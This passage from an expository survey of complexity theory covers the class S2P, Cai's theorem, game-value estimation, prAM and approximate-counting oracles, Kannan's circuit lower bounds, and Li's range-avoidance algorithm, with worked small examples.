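Fortnow and colleagues derive Cai's theorem from a more general result about zero-sum games. In such a game, each player picks a strategy without seeing the other's choice, and a matrix sets how much one pays the other. An S2P game becomes a zero-sum game if the prover for "no" pays the prover for "yes" V(x, y, z), which is 1 if y wins and 0 if z wins.

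If both players may choose at random, then by von Neumann's minmax theorem the game has a value v such that the prover for "yes" can secure an average payoff of at least v and the prover for "no" can keep it to at most v. On a "yes" input v = 1, since an irrefutable witness always gives a payoff of 1, and on a "no" input v = 0. An estimate of v with an error below 1/2 therefore decides the question. In the two-by-two identity matrix, each player's best strategy is to toss a fair coin, and v = 1/2. Cai's loop can give either verdict on that matrix, depending on its random choices, while an algorithm that estimates v should return a number near 1/2 every time.

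Computing v exactly is much harder. For a matrix with 2^n rows whose entries a small circuit computes, the problem is complete for exponential time. Fortnow and colleagues show that an estimate with a small additive error is within reach of a ZPP^NP algorithm. They use a method by which Freund and Schapire had solved ordinary zero-sum games:

1. Give every opponent a weight of 1.
2. Find a witness that does nearly as well as possible against an opponent drawn at random in proportion to the weights, and add it to a list.
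3. Multiply the weight of every opponent that loses to this witness by a fixed number β below 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has T witnesses.

Against any distribution of opponents, some witness wins with probability at least v. Ignoring the small loss from "nearly", the weighted opponents therefore lose at least vT times on average over T rounds. Freund and Schapire proved that this total exceeds the number of losses of the best single opponent by at most 3√(T ln N), where N is the number of opponents. So even the best opponent loses to at least a fraction

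v − 3√(ln N / T)

of the listed witnesses. With N = 2^100 and T = 10,000, the subtracted term is just under 1/4. On a "yes" input, every opponent then loses to about three quarters of the list or more.

Freund and Schapire's rule sets β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln N / T)), about 0.895 here, so each loss reduces an opponent's weight by about a tenth. Cai's loop is the extreme case β = 0, in which a single loss eliminates an opponent and the rest remain equally likely. That suits S2P games, where the only opponent that must be kept is one that never loses. In a general game every opponent may lose sometimes, so the algorithm has to distinguish those that lose often from those that lose rarely.

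There are too many weights to write down (2^100), but the list of witnesses determines them all. An opponent that has lost j times has weight β^j, and a fast algorithm can compute j for any opponent. To sample opponents by weight, Fortnow and colleagues give each one a number of tickets proportional to its weight, then draw a ticket uniformly with the exact sampler of Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank.

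In the eight-opponent game from the section on the main loop, opponent 6 has lost twice and each of the others once after the witnesses 000 and 001. With β = 1/2, each loss halves an opponent's tickets, so if each opponent starts with four, opponent 6 now has one and the others have two each. The next draw picks opponent 6 with probability 1/15 and each of the others with probability 2/15. Cai's loop would have stopped here, because every opponent has lost at least once.

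Step 2 uses a random sample of opponents and binary search with the NP oracle, and it can fail. To avoid wrong answers, the algorithm ends by testing its estimate u of the value v, using a list of witnesses and a list of opponents. With the NP oracle, it checks that every opponent loses to at least a fraction u − δ/2 of the witnesses, which proves that v is at least u − δ/2. It also checks that no witness beats more than a fraction u + δ/2 of the opponents, which proves that v is at most u + δ/2. If either check fails, the algorithm outputs "don't know".

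This method yields near-optimal strategies for both sides as well as the value. In an S2P game, the winning side's list is one of the strong collectively irrefutable sets of the previous section. Given a circuit C with n inputs whose smallest equivalent has size s, the method can also produce an equivalent circuit of size proportional to ns + n log n. In this case, the rows of the game are small circuits, the columns are inputs, and a near-optimal strategy is a collection of circuits whose majority agrees with C on every input.

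Conversely, estimating v reduces to a game of the S2P kind. Lipton and Young had shown that each player has a near-optimal strategy that picks at random from a short list. To decide whether v lies clearly above or clearly below a threshold, the judge takes such a list from each prover and compares the average payment over all pairs with the threshold. This is an S2P game, except that there may be no irrefutable list when v is too close to the threshold. Fortnow and colleagues conclude that the estimation problem is complete for the promise version of S2P, in which an irrefutable string is guaranteed only on some inputs. To their knowledge, it was the first natural problem shown to be complete for that class.

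The type of error matters because an estimate within a constant factor of v would distinguish v = 0 from any positive value. Since v is positive exactly when every opponent loses to some witness, such an estimate would answer a Π2 question. If these estimates were possible within Σ2, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

Fortnow and colleagues show that a deterministic algorithm for the estimation, using only an NP oracle, would imply that EXP^NP, exponential time with an NP oracle, contains a language without polynomial-size circuits. If every language in EXP^NP had such circuits, EXP^NP would equal MA by known theorems and would therefore lie in S2P. The deterministic algorithm would place S2P in P^NP, so EXP^NP would equal P^NP, which a standard diagonal argument rules out. Fortnow and colleagues regard proving circuit lower bounds for EXP^NP as major progress. The known unconditional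 deterministic algorithms use stronger oracles.

### Following the best extension with an Arthur–Merlin oracle

In an Arthur–Merlin protocol, the verifier sends random coins, an all-powerful prover replies, and the verifier runs a fast check to accept or reject. A problem is in prAM, the promise version of the class AM, if on "yes" inputs every coin sequence has an acceptable reply, while on "no" inputs at most half of them do. Some inputs may meet neither condition. A prAM oracle may answer either way on such inputs, and an algorithm that queries it must still reach the right result.

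Chakaravarthy and Roy proved in 2008 that S2P lies in P^prAM, the class of languages that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can decide with a prAM oracle. Their algorithm keeps Cai's outer loop but replaces the random sample. Suppose x is a "yes" input and Q is the set of surviving opponents. The goodness of a prefix is the largest share of Q that any one witness beginning with that prefix beats. The empty prefix has goodness 1, because an irrefutable witness extends it.

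The algorithm then extends the prefix one bit at a time. At each step, at least one of the two longer prefixes has the same goodness as the current one. Comparing them exactly is too hard, but the prAM oracle can distinguish a goodness of at least ρ from one of at most ρ − 1/n². The goodness therefore falls by at most 1/n² per bit, and after n bits the algorithm has a witness that beats at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of Q. For n = 100, this fraction is 99%, so 16 witnesses are enough to beat all 2^100 opponents.

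On a "no" input, the starting goodness may be below 1 and the search may return anything. Chakaravarthy and Roy therefore also run the mirror-image search, which collects opponents instead of witnesses. They then use one NP query per result to check whether it is collectively irrefutable. Only the winning side of an S2P game can have such a set.

This gives another proof of Cai's theorem. A randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can simulate the prAM oracle by tossing the verifier's coins itself and asking the NP oracle whether some reply would make the verifier accept. The simulation may make mistakes, but the final check detects them, and the algorithm then outputs "don't know". The collapse that Chakaravarthy and Roy derive from a ZPP^NP algorithm for FindIC also follows from an algorithm for FindIC with a prAM oracle.

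### Games without an irrefutable string

The search for a good prefix depends on an irrefutable string, but the lemma of Goldreich and Wigderson from the previous section applies to every matrix. It shows that a matrix with 2^a rows and 2^b columns has a collectively irrefutable set of at most b rows or at most a columns. A slightly weaker bound, with b + 1 rows, has a short proof.

Suppose that for every nonempty set of columns, some row beats at least half of them. Then we can collect such rows one at a time, as in Cai's loop, removing the columns each row beats, and no columns remain after *b* + 1 steps. Otherwise, there is a nonempty set of columns such that every row beats fewer than half of them. If we draw *a* columns from this set independently at random, a given row beats all of them with probability below 2^(−*a*). There are 2^*a* rows, so by the union bound, the probability that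 some row beats all the drawn columns is below 1. Hence, for some choice of *a* columns, no row beats them all.

The proof does not give an efficient algorithm because it provides no way to find the set to draw from. Chakaravarthy and Roy get around this by building a new game in which the row player submits a list of b rows and wins if any of them beats the column. If the original matrix has a collectively irrefutable set of b rows, the new game has an irrefutable list. They build a similar game for lists of a columns. By the lemma, at least one of the two games has an irrefutable list, and their algorithm for S2P games then finds a collectively irrefutable set of lists. Merging these lists gives at most b² rows or a² columns of the original matrix, which is at most 10,000 strings when a = b = 100.

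### Deciding the game by approximate counting

In November 2026, Hirsch and Volkovich improved both the oracle and the size of the set. Their oracle takes a circuit C and a number m, and answers "yes" if at least m strings satisfy C and "no" if at most m/2 do. Between these limits, it may give either answer. This problem is complete for prSBP, so P^prSBP is deterministic polynomial time with approximate counting. A query with m = 1 decides satisfiability, so the oracle is at least as strong as an NP oracle. The algorithm can also use it to estimate a count to within any factor 1 + ε in time polynomial in 1/ε, and the estimate is zero exactly when the count is zero.

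The class SBP lies between MA and AM. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle* (Hirsch and Volkovich, 2026) describes how the prSBP and prAM oracles differ. Both estimate the size of a set, but for prSBP a fast algorithm must be able to check membership in the set directly, while for prAM it may need a certificate to do so. P^prSBP is therefore contained in P^prAM.

The goodness of a prefix depends on the best witness that extends it, and the only proof that the goodness is high is that witness itself. The average over all extensions is easier to estimate because it is a ratio of two counts. The paper on the linear ordering principle had used averages to find the smallest element of a very large ordered set. In an S2P game, however, a witness that is better than average may still be very weak. For example, if one row is all ones and every other row is all zeros, a witness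 beats on average only a fraction 2^(−a) of the opponents.

Hirsch and Volkovich solve this by working on whichever side is currently doing better. Let V be a matrix with 2^a rows and 2^b columns. The procedure keeps a list R of rows and a list T of columns, both initially empty. Y is the set of rows that beat every column in T, and Z is the set of columns that beat every row in R. Each round runs as follows.

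1. If Z is empty, output R and stop. If Y is empty, output T and stop.
2. Estimate the number of ones and the number of zeros in the part of the matrix where the rows of Y meet the columns of Z, each to within a factor of 2.
3. If the estimate for the ones is at least as large, find a row in Y that beats more than a quarter of Z, and add it to R. Otherwise, find a column in Z that beats more than a quarter of Y, and add it to T.

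Suppose the ones have the larger estimate. Their true number is at least half the number of zeros, so they make up at least a third of the entries, and the average row in Y beats at least a third of Z. To find a row nearly as good, the procedure fixes the row's bits one at a time. For each value of the next bit, it estimates how many rows of Y begin with the bits fixed so far followed by that value, and how many ones those rows contain, and divides to get the average number of ones per row. It keeps the value with the higher estimated average. One of the two values has a true average at least as high as before, since the old average is a weighted mean of the two.

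Estimation errors can make the procedure choose the wrong bit, but each bit lowers the average by a factor of at most (1 + ε)². With ε = 1/(8d), where d is the larger of a and b, all the bits together lower it by a factor of at most e^(1/4), about 1.284. Since this is less than 4/3, the final row beats more than (1/3) · (3/4) = 1/4 of Z. For a = b = 100, ε is 1/800. The search for a column works the same way with ones and zeros exchanged.

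Each round thus multiplies the product |Y| · |Z| by less than 3/4. The product starts at 2^(a+b) and is at least 1 while both sets are nonempty. Every three rounds reduce it to less than half, so the procedure stops within 3(a + b) + 1 rounds, which is 601 for a = b = 100. This bound is loose, since (3/4)^482 · 2^200 is already below 1. Each round adds one string to one of the lists, so the output has at most as many strings as there were rounds.

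In any matrix, the procedure outputs a collectively irrefutable list. In an S2P game, this list also shows whether the input is a "yes" or a "no". On a "yes" input, there is an irrefutable row. It beats every column in T, so it never leaves Y. Y is therefore never empty, and the procedure must end with R. On a "no" input, it must end with T. When the oracle is free to choose its answer, its choice can affect which strings end up on the list, but not which prover the list belongs to.

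The game with eight opponents shows why the procedure needs both sides. Write the opponents 1 to 8 as 000 to 111, and suppose for simplicity that all estimates are exact. The matrix has 17 ones and 47 zeros, so the procedure looks for a column. Opponents 1 to 4 beat six witnesses each, while opponents 5 to 8 beat 5.75 on average, so the first bit is 0. The remaining choices are ties, and the procedure may settle on opponent 1. Only rows 000 and 111 beat this opponent, so choosing it just removes the six weaker witnesses. The two remaining rows have 13 ones and 3 zeros, so the procedure now looks for a row. Row 000 beats five opponents and row 111 beats all eight, so the procedure chooses 111. Z is then empty, R = {111}, and the answer is "yes".

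In the changed game, where opponent 7 beats every witness, 49 of the 64 entries are zeros, again a majority. Opponents 1 to 4 average 6 zeros and opponents 5 to 8 average 6.25, so the procedure keeps the second group. Within that group, opponents 5 and 6 average 5.5 zeros and opponents 7 and 8 average 7, so it keeps 7 and 8. Opponent 7 has 8 zeros and opponent 8 has 6, so the procedure chooses opponent 7. This empties Y, and the procedure answers "no" after one round.

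The result also covers the promise version of S2P, and therefore the zero-sum games above. A deterministic algorithm with an approximate-counting oracle can estimate the value of such a game by binary search.

The procedure cannot make all its queries at once, because each round depends on what the earlier rounds chose. Hirsch and Volkovich ask whether a version with parallel queries exists. Such a version would imply that PP, the class of problems decided by a majority vote over computation paths, contains P^NP. Whether PP contains P^NP is an open problem. The containment fails relative to some oracle, so a proof would need methods that do not carry over to every oracle.

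### Removing the coins under a hardness assumption

Nobody knows how to decide S2P deterministically with an ordinary NP oracle without an unproved assumption. Shaltiel and Umans use an assumption about single-valued nondeterministic circuits. Such a circuit takes an input w and a guess, and outputs two bits, a flag and a value. It computes a language L if, for every w, some guess sets the flag to 1 and the value is correct whenever the flag is 1.

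Let E^NP be the class of languages that a deterministic algorithm with an NP oracle decides in time 2^(cn) for some constant c. The assumption is the following:

There are a language L in E^NP and a constant ε > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large n, no single-valued nondeterministic circuit of size at most 2^(εn) computes L on inputs of length n.

Under this assumption, a deterministic sampler can replace the random one in Cai's loop (see the section on sampling), so S2P = P^NP. The same replacement makes the circuit learner of Bshouty and colleagues deterministic.

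A standard way to turn hardness into samples is to use a hard function to generate a short list of strings that no small circuit can distinguish from random ones. Here the circuits may query a SAT oracle in parallel, so the standard construction needs a language that is hard even for them. Shaltiel and Umans prove that the weaker assumption about single-valued circuits is enough.

The difficulty in that proof is that a guess can include a satisfying assignment but cannot show that a formula is unsatisfiable. The proof therefore encodes the language as a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. To evaluate the polynomial at a point, the circuit looks at a random curve through that point. The fraction of all points whose query is satisfiable is built into the circuit, and the fraction on a random curve is almost the same. The circuit guesses nearly that many points on the curve, along with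 satisfying assignments for their queries, and treats the remaining queries as unsatisfiable. Only a few of those answers can be wrong, and the circuit can correct them because the polynomial has low degree on the curve.

Chakaravarthy and Roy reach the same conclusion in another way. They take L from NE ∩ coNE, where both "yes" and "no" answers have certificates checkable in time 2^(cn). Every such language is in E^NP, so this is a stronger assumption. Miltersen and Vinodchandran had used it to show that AM equals NP, and their construction also replaces a prAM oracle with an NP oracle. Since S2P lies in P^prAM, it then lies in P^NP.

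Hirsch and Volkovich's procedure reduces deciding the game to approximate counting, so S2P = P^NP if a deterministic algorithm with an NP oracle can count approximately, whether or not that algorithm comes from a hard function. But the existence of such an algorithm would itself imply a circuit lower bound. According to Hirsch and Volkovich, Aydinlioğlu and colleagues showed that E^NP would then contain a language that needs ordinary circuits of size 2^n/n.

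### Where the upper bounds stand

S2P now has two upper bounds that nobody knows how to compare, ZPP^NP and P^prSBP. Both lie in BPP^NP, because a randomized machine with an NP oracle can count approximately, though it may occasionally make a mistake. In an S2P game, a final query can check the collectively irrefutable set, but an arbitrary P^prSBP computation need not end with anything that an NP oracle could check.

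In the other direction, Hirsch and Volkovich ask whether ZPP^NP is contained in P^prSBP. The natural approach is to count the coin sequences on which the ZPP^NP machine outputs "yes". However, checking its output on a given sequence requires the answers to its NP queries, and an "unsatisfiable" answer has no known short certificate.

Chakaravarthy and Roy overcame this for machines that ask all their queries at once, using a prAM oracle. Suppose that on some coin sequence exactly r of the machine's formulas are satisfiable. Satisfying assignments for r formulas then identify all the satisfiable ones, and so give the correct answer to every query. For each possible r, the algorithm compares the number of coin sequences on which satisfying assignments for at least r formulas can lead to "yes" with the number on which they can lead to "no". The first number is noticeably larger for some r exactly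 when the input is a "yes" input. The argument fails when later queries depend on earlier answers, because a false "unsatisfiable" can lead the machine to different formulas, more of which may be satisfiable.

It is also open whether S2P equals ZPP^NP. If it does, then ZPP^NP is contained in P^prSBP, which would also settle the question of Hirsch and Volkovich. Under the hypothesis of Klivans and van Melkebeek from the previous section, BPP^NP equals P^NP, so S2P, ZPP^NP and P^prSBP are all the same class. Proving any two of them different would refute that hypothesis and show that P differs from NP.

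## Why S2P has no circuits of any fixed polynomial size

For every number k, S2P contains a language that has no circuits of size n^k. Unlike an algorithm, a Boolean circuit handles inputs of only one length. It consists of gates, each of which computes "and", "or" or "not" from input bits or the outputs of other gates, and its size is the number of gates. A language has circuits of size n^k if, for every sufficiently large n, some circuit with at most n^k gates answers correctly on all inputs of length n. The circuits for different lengths can be unrelated, and there need not be an algorithm that constructs them.

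The result shows that no single polynomial bounds the circuit size of every language in S2P. The language that lacks circuits of size n^k may change with k, and a language without circuits of size n^5 may still have circuits of size n^6. The result therefore doesn't show that any particular S2P language is outside P/poly.

### Kannan's theorem

There are too few small circuits to compute every function. In a circuit with s gates, each gate has one of three types and takes at most two inputs, chosen from the n input bits and the s gate outputs. This allows at most 3(n + s)² choices per gate, and so at most (3(n + s)²)^s circuits. For n = 100 and s = 100² = 10,000, there are fewer than 2^282,000 circuits. But there are 2^1,000,000 ways to label the first million inputs of length 100 with "yes" or "no", so circuits of this size can together produce only a tiny fraction of the labellings.

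In 1982 Ravi Kannan used this kind of counting to find hard languages in the polynomial hierarchy. One way to define such a language L_k for a given k is to list, for each n, the first n^(k+1) inputs of length n in dictionary order, and let t be the first labelling of this list that no circuit of size n^k produces. L_k contains an input x if x is on the list and t labels it 1. When n is large, there are more labellings than circuits, so t exists. For the few small n where the count fails, L_k contains no inputs of length n.

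For example, a circuit with two input bits, a and b, and at most one gate can compute "a and b", "a or b", "not a", "not b", a or b alone. On the inputs 00, 01 and 10, these functions produce the labellings 000, 011, 110, 101, 001 and 010. The labellings 100 and 111 are missing. The first is 100, so the language contains 00 but not 01 or 10. A circuit for it needs a second gate, as in "not (a or b)".

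L_k is in the polynomial hierarchy because x belongs to it exactly when there is a labelling t such that

- t labels x with 1;
- every circuit of size n^k disagrees with t somewhere on the list;
- for every earlier labelling, some circuit of size n^k agrees with it on the whole list.

The list has polynomial length, so a fast algorithm can compare a circuit with a labelling. The condition has the form exists-forall-exists, which puts L_k in the third level of the hierarchy. Gajulapalli and colleagues report that Kannan's first construction gave languages in the fourth level. The difference doesn't matter below, where the hierarchy collapses into S2P.

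### The Karp–Lipton theorem and Sengupta's observation

In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if SAT has polynomial-size circuits, the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Michael Sipser improved the result to a collapse to the second level. Cai recounts a much shorter proof, which he traces to John Hopcroft in 1981. He credits Samik Sengupta with noticing that this proof gives a collapse to S2P.

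Suppose that SAT has polynomial-size circuits, and let L be any language in Π2. By Cook's theorem, a fast algorithm can turn an input x and a string z into a formula φ(x, z) such that

x ∈ L if and only if φ(x, z) is satisfiable for every z.

In Sengupta's game, the witness y is a circuit that supposedly decides SAT, and the opponent z selects the formula φ(x, z). The judge uses y in place of a SAT oracle to search for a satisfying assignment one variable at a time, as in *Separating Circuits* (2021). If the finished assignment satisfies φ(x, z), y wins. Otherwise, z wins.

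The judge runs in polynomial time because y has polynomial size and φ(x, z) has polynomially many variables. Padding keeps all the formulas in the search at the same length, so one circuit is enough.

If x is in L, let y be a correct circuit for SAT, which exists by assumption. Every challenge z selects a satisfiable formula, and because y is correct, the search finds a satisfying assignment. So y beats every z.

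If x is not in L, some z selects an unsatisfiable formula. No circuit can lead the judge to a satisfying assignment, so this z beats every y.

For example, let L contain the circuits x that have no smaller equivalent. The prover for "no" submits a smaller circuit z, and φ(x, z) is satisfiable exactly when x and z differ on some input. If z is not a circuit smaller than x, φ(x, z) is always true. When x has no smaller equivalent, the judge can use a correct SAT circuit to find an input on which x differs from any smaller z. If x has a smaller equivalent, the prover for "no" wins by submitting it, because the two circuits agree on every input.

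The game shows that Π2 ⊆ S2P. Since S2P ⊆ Σ2, it follows that Π2 ⊆ Σ2, so the polynomial hierarchy collapses to Σ2 = Π2. S2P lies between these two classes, so the entire hierarchy equals S2P.

Hopcroft's proof uses the same circuit but has only one prover. Whether some circuit finds a satisfying assignment for φ(x, z) for every z is a Σ2 question, which gives Π2 ⊆ Σ2. Sengupta added that on "no" inputs a single challenge defeats all circuits, correct or not.

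Without the assumption about SAT, inputs outside L still have an irrefutable challenge. But when x is in L, every small circuit might fail on some satisfiable φ(x, z), and then neither side would have an irrefutable string.

### Two cases, one of which must hold

Fix k. Either SAT has polynomial-size circuits or it doesn't.

- If it doesn't, then in particular SAT has no circuits of size n^k. SAT is in NP, which S2P contains, so SAT is the required language.
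- If it does, the polynomial hierarchy equals S2P. Kannan's language L_k is in the hierarchy, so it is in S2P, and it has no circuits of size n^k.

In both cases, S2P contains a language without circuits of size n^k. The proof uses only the definition of S2P, Kannan's theorem and Sengupta's observation, not Cai's simulation of the game.

The argument also shows that proving S2P is not contained in P/poly is exactly as hard as proving that NP is not. If SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, then SAT is itself a language in S2P outside P/poly. If SAT does have polynomial-size circuits, then every language in the polynomial hierarchy has them too, by a standard proof that Hirsch and Volkovich include, and so every language in S2P is in P/poly.

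Cai's 2001 report states the collapse to S2P but not the circuit bound. Gajulapalli and colleagues credit the bound to the 2007 journal version.

### What Cai's simulation adds

The same two cases had already shown that, for every k, ZPP^NP contains a language without circuits of size n^k. When SAT has polynomial-size circuits, the bound follows from Köbler and Watanabe's proof, in *New Collapse Consequences of NP Having Small Circuits*, that the hierarchy then collapses to ZPP^NP. They showed that a self-reducible language with such circuits is *low* for ZPP^NP, which means that giving the NP oracle access to it adds no power. With SAT as that language, ZPP with a Σ2 oracle is no stronger than ZPP^NP, so ZPP^NP contains Σ2. Their proof uses the circuit-learning algorithm of Bshouty and colleagues.

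Since S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP, a collapse to S2P is also a collapse to ZPP^NP, and a hard language in S2P is also in ZPP^NP. Cai's theorem thus gives new proofs of both results for ZPP^NP. But a hard language in ZPP^NP might lie outside S2P, so Köbler and Watanabe's bound for ZPP^NP doesn't imply the same bound for S2P.

If SAT has small circuits, Sengupta's game decides any Π2 question. Cai's loop then decides the game by sampling, using random coins and a SAT oracle in place of the provers. The witnesses it collects are candidate SAT circuits, and each new circuit must find satisfying assignments for all the sampled challenges.

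### An argument that names no hard language

We can't tell from the two cases which S2P language is hard. If SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, SAT is hard, but we don't know whether L_k belongs to S2P. If SAT has such circuits, L_k belongs to S2P, but SAT may be easy. We could combine the two languages, for example by using the first bit of the input to choose between a question about SAT and one about L_k. The combined language is hard in both cases, but we can show that it belongs to S2P only if SAT has polynomial-size circuits.

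According to Gajulapalli and colleagues, other work had given explicit hard languages in Σ2 and in PP. But nobody could name a language in S2P and prove that it needs circuits of more than linear size. This changed with new algorithms for range avoidance, the problem of finding a string that a given circuit never outputs.

We can find a hard function by applying range avoidance to an evaluator circuit, which takes the description of a small circuit and outputs that small circuit's answers on a list of inputs. A string that the evaluator never outputs is a list of answers that no small circuit gives on those inputs.

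Random sampling with an NP oracle easily finds such a labelling, but two runs would almost certainly produce different ones, so their answers for different inputs would not belong to one language. Chen, Hirahara and Ren (2023), in *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*, therefore look for a *single-valued* algorithm, which here is a game in which either prover can force the judge to output one particular labelling.

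Their algorithm works at infinitely many lengths, and it needs one extra bit per length to indicate whether it works at that length. Li (2023), in *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size: Simplified, Truly Uniform*, found a simpler algorithm that works at every length and needs no extra bit.

### Li's algorithm for range avoidance

Let C be a circuit that maps r bits to 2r bits. Li uses a reduction by Oliver Korten that arranges strings on a binary tree. The leaves are the halves of all 2^(2r) strings of 2r bits, placed side by side, so each string occupies two neighbouring leaves with the same parent.

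The procedure fills in the tree from the leaves upward. At each node, it joins the values of the two children into a 2r-bit string and looks for the first x in dictionary order with C(x) equal to that string. If there is one, it writes x at the node. Otherwise, the joined string is outside the range of C, so the procedure outputs it and stops. It must stop at some node, since otherwise C would produce all 2^(2r) strings from only 2^r inputs.

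For example, let r = 1, C(0) = 01 and C(1) = 00. The eight leaves are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The parent of the first two leaves gets the value 1, because C(1) = 00. The parent of the next two gets 0, because C(0) = 01. These two parents are siblings, and their values join to 10. C never outputs 10, so 10 is the answer.

The tree is exponentially large, so a judge cannot repeat the whole process. Li's main idea is to choose the order so that the completed work has a short description. The process finishes the left subtree of a node, then the right subtree, and then the node itself. When it stops, the completed part consists of at most 2r + 2 whole subtrees. The root of each subtree determines everything below it, because applying C to a node's value gives the values of its children. So a description only needs to record the roots and the stopping point. For r = 100, the tree has 2^201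 leaves, but the roots take at most 202 · 100 = 20,200 bits.

In the resulting game, both provers submit such a description. If the descriptions differ, the judge finds a node where they disagree and looks at its children. If the descriptions also disagree about a child, the judge moves down to that child. If they agree about both children, the judge can settle the dispute on the spot:

- when one description gives a value x and the other claims that none exists, x is right if C(x) equals the joined string;
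- when both give a suitable value, the smaller one is right, because the process always takes the first.

If the disagreement continues down to a leaf, the judge knows the correct value there. The search takes at most 2r + 1 steps, and the correct description always wins. Either prover can therefore force the correct output by submitting that description. The judge in the proof that S2P contains P^NP similarly compares two records at a point where they differ.

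### Explicit hard languages and the 2^n/n bound

For every k, we can now define a language in S2P that has no circuits of size n^k. If d bits are enough to describe any circuit of size n^k, we apply Li's algorithm to the map that takes such a description to the circuit's answers on the first 2d inputs of length n. The output is a labelling of these inputs that no circuit of size n^k produces, and the language contains the inputs labelled 1. For n = 100 and k = 2, d is below 282,000, so the labelling covers fewer than 564,000 inputs. To decide whether x belongs to the language, the judge computes the labelling from the provers' two descriptions and outputs the bit for x.

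This language has no circuits of size n^k at any sufficiently large input length. The two-case argument proves a weaker lower bound, because SAT could lack polynomial-size circuits and still have small circuits at many lengths.

With more time, the method can label all 2^n inputs instead of a short initial list. In S2E, the exponential-time version of S2P, the judge may run for 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c, and the provers' strings may be that long. Li proved that S2E contains a language that needs circuits of size 2^n/n at every sufficiently large length. This is close to the maximum, because every function of n bits has a circuit of size at most 2^n/n times a factor that approaches 1 as n grows, by results that Chen and colleagues cite.

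The two-case argument cannot prove this bound. Suppose we want a language in S2E without circuits of size h(n). In the case where SAT has circuits of size h, the formulas that describe the hard language have length at least about h(n), so a SAT circuit for them may have size about h(h(n)). A prover has to write this circuit down and the judge has to run it, so h(h(n)) cannot be much larger than 2^n. This rules out h(n) = 2^√n, for example, because h(400) = 2^20 and h(2^20) = 2^1024, far above 2^400. A function h for which h(h(n)) is about 2^n is called half-exponential, and it grows faster than every polynomial.

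No one overcame this barrier for more than two decades. Kannan had claimed an exponential lower bound on circuit size for Σ2E ∩ Π2E, the exponential-time version of Σ2 ∩ Π2, but in 1999 Miltersen, Vinodchandran and Watanabe found a gap in his proof. They proved such a bound for a larger class, exponential time with a Σ2 oracle, which was the smallest class known to have one until 2023. Li's theorem implies Kannan's claim because S2E is contained in Σ2E ∩ Π2E.

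Li uses Cai's simulation to extend the 2^n/n bound from S2E to the exponential-time version of ZPP^NP. The simulation also turns the range avoidance game into a randomized algorithm that uses an NP oracle and outputs the same string on almost every run. One application is constructing Ramsey graphs, which have no large set of vertices that are all connected to each other or all unconnected. A random graph almost always has this property, but picking one at random gives a different graph on each run. The algorithm from the simulation gives the same graph with high probability.

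*Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time* shows that hard languages are also typical of S2E, in a sense defined by a game. Two players take turns fixing a language's answers on more and more inputs. On every turn, one player can use Li's algorithm to fix the answers for a whole input length. The resulting language then needs circuits of size 2^n/n at infinitely many lengths, whatever the other player does.

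### Smaller classes with the same bound

The description that wins Li's game depends only on n and k, not on the input x. The hard languages are therefore in O2P, the *oblivious* version of S2P, where one witness must be irrefutable for all "yes" inputs of the same length, and one opposing witness for all "no" inputs of that length. Gajulapalli and colleagues used this to prove that O2P has no circuits of any fixed polynomial size.

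Every language in O2P has circuits of some polynomial size, because we can build the two irrefutable strings for length n into a circuit that runs the judge on them. O2P therefore lies inside P/poly, although no single polynomial bounds the circuit size of all its languages.

For the same reason, the two-case argument fails for O2P. When SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, the argument uses SAT as the hard language, but SAT cannot then be in O2P. Chakaravarthy and Roy proved in 2006 that the polynomial hierarchy collapses to O2P if SAT has polynomial-size circuits. The circuit lower bound for O2P came almost two decades later, and its proof relied on range avoidance.

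Still smaller classes use linear orders. In 2024 Korten and Toniann Pitassi defined L2P, in which each input x comes with an ordering of all strings of some polynomial length. A fast algorithm can compare any two strings, and the answer for x is the first bit of the smallest string. L2P is contained in S2P because a judge can answer with the first bit of the smaller of the two submitted strings, so a prover who submits the smallest string of all forces the correct answer. Korten and Pitassi proved that L2P has no circuits of any fixed polynomial size, and Hirsch and Volkovich report that its exponential-time version also has an exponential lower bound on circuit size.

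In the class OMIN, the ordering depends only on the length of the input x, and a fast algorithm computes the answer from x and the smallest string in the ordering. Hirsch, Volkovich and Ryan Williams proved the circuit bound for OMIN in 2026. In November 2026, Hirsch and Volkovich proved that the hierarchy collapses to OMIN if SAT has polynomial-size circuits. No smaller class is known to have both properties.

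They also defined a class OM inside OMIN. For each input length, an algorithm with a certain oracle computes an advice string, a test confirms that the advice is good, and a fast algorithm uses it to decide every input of that length. The table includes P^prMA, deterministic polynomial time with an oracle for the promise version of MA, which is also contained in S2P.

| Class | Does the hierarchy collapse to it if SAT has polynomial-size circuits? | Does it lack circuits of size n^k for every k? |
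|---|---|---|
| S2P | yes | yes |
| O2P | yes | yes |
| L2P | yes | yes |
| P^prMA | yes | yes |
| OMIN | yes | yes |
| OM | yes | open |
| P^NP | open | open |

In July 2026, Ren and Williams proved a 2^n/n bound for the exponential-time version of P^prMA, again through range avoidance. Their algorithm needs one bit of advice per length, as Chen and colleagues' algorithm did.

### The open cases P^NP and NP

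The two-case argument would apply to P^NP if polynomial-size circuits for SAT implied that the hierarchy collapses to P^NP. Cai notes that this implication fails relative to some oracle. Christopher Wilson had constructed an oracle relative to which every language in P^NP has linear-size circuits. Li's bound holds relative to every oracle, so relative to Wilson's, S2P contains languages without circuits of size n². Wilson's oracle therefore separates S2P from P^NP, and a proof of the circuit bound for P^NP needs methods that don't work relative to every oracle.

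Hirsch and Volkovich cite a theorem of Chen, McKay, Murray and Williams that the bound for P^NP is equivalent to a weak form of the Karp–Lipton theorem, so any proof of the bound would also prove a collapse of this kind. There is reason to expect the bound to be true, because under the hardness assumptions in the previous section S2P equals P^NP, so P^NP has the same hard languages.

Without such assumptions, researchers can prove only far weaker bounds. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.5n, minus a lower-order term, as the best known lower bound on circuit size for any function in P. Even for E^NP, which allows exponential time and an NP oracle, nobody had a bound above linear until an OpenAI algorithm for satisfiability led to one of order n · √(log n). A bound of n² for P^NP would also apply to E^NP, since E^NP contains P^NP.

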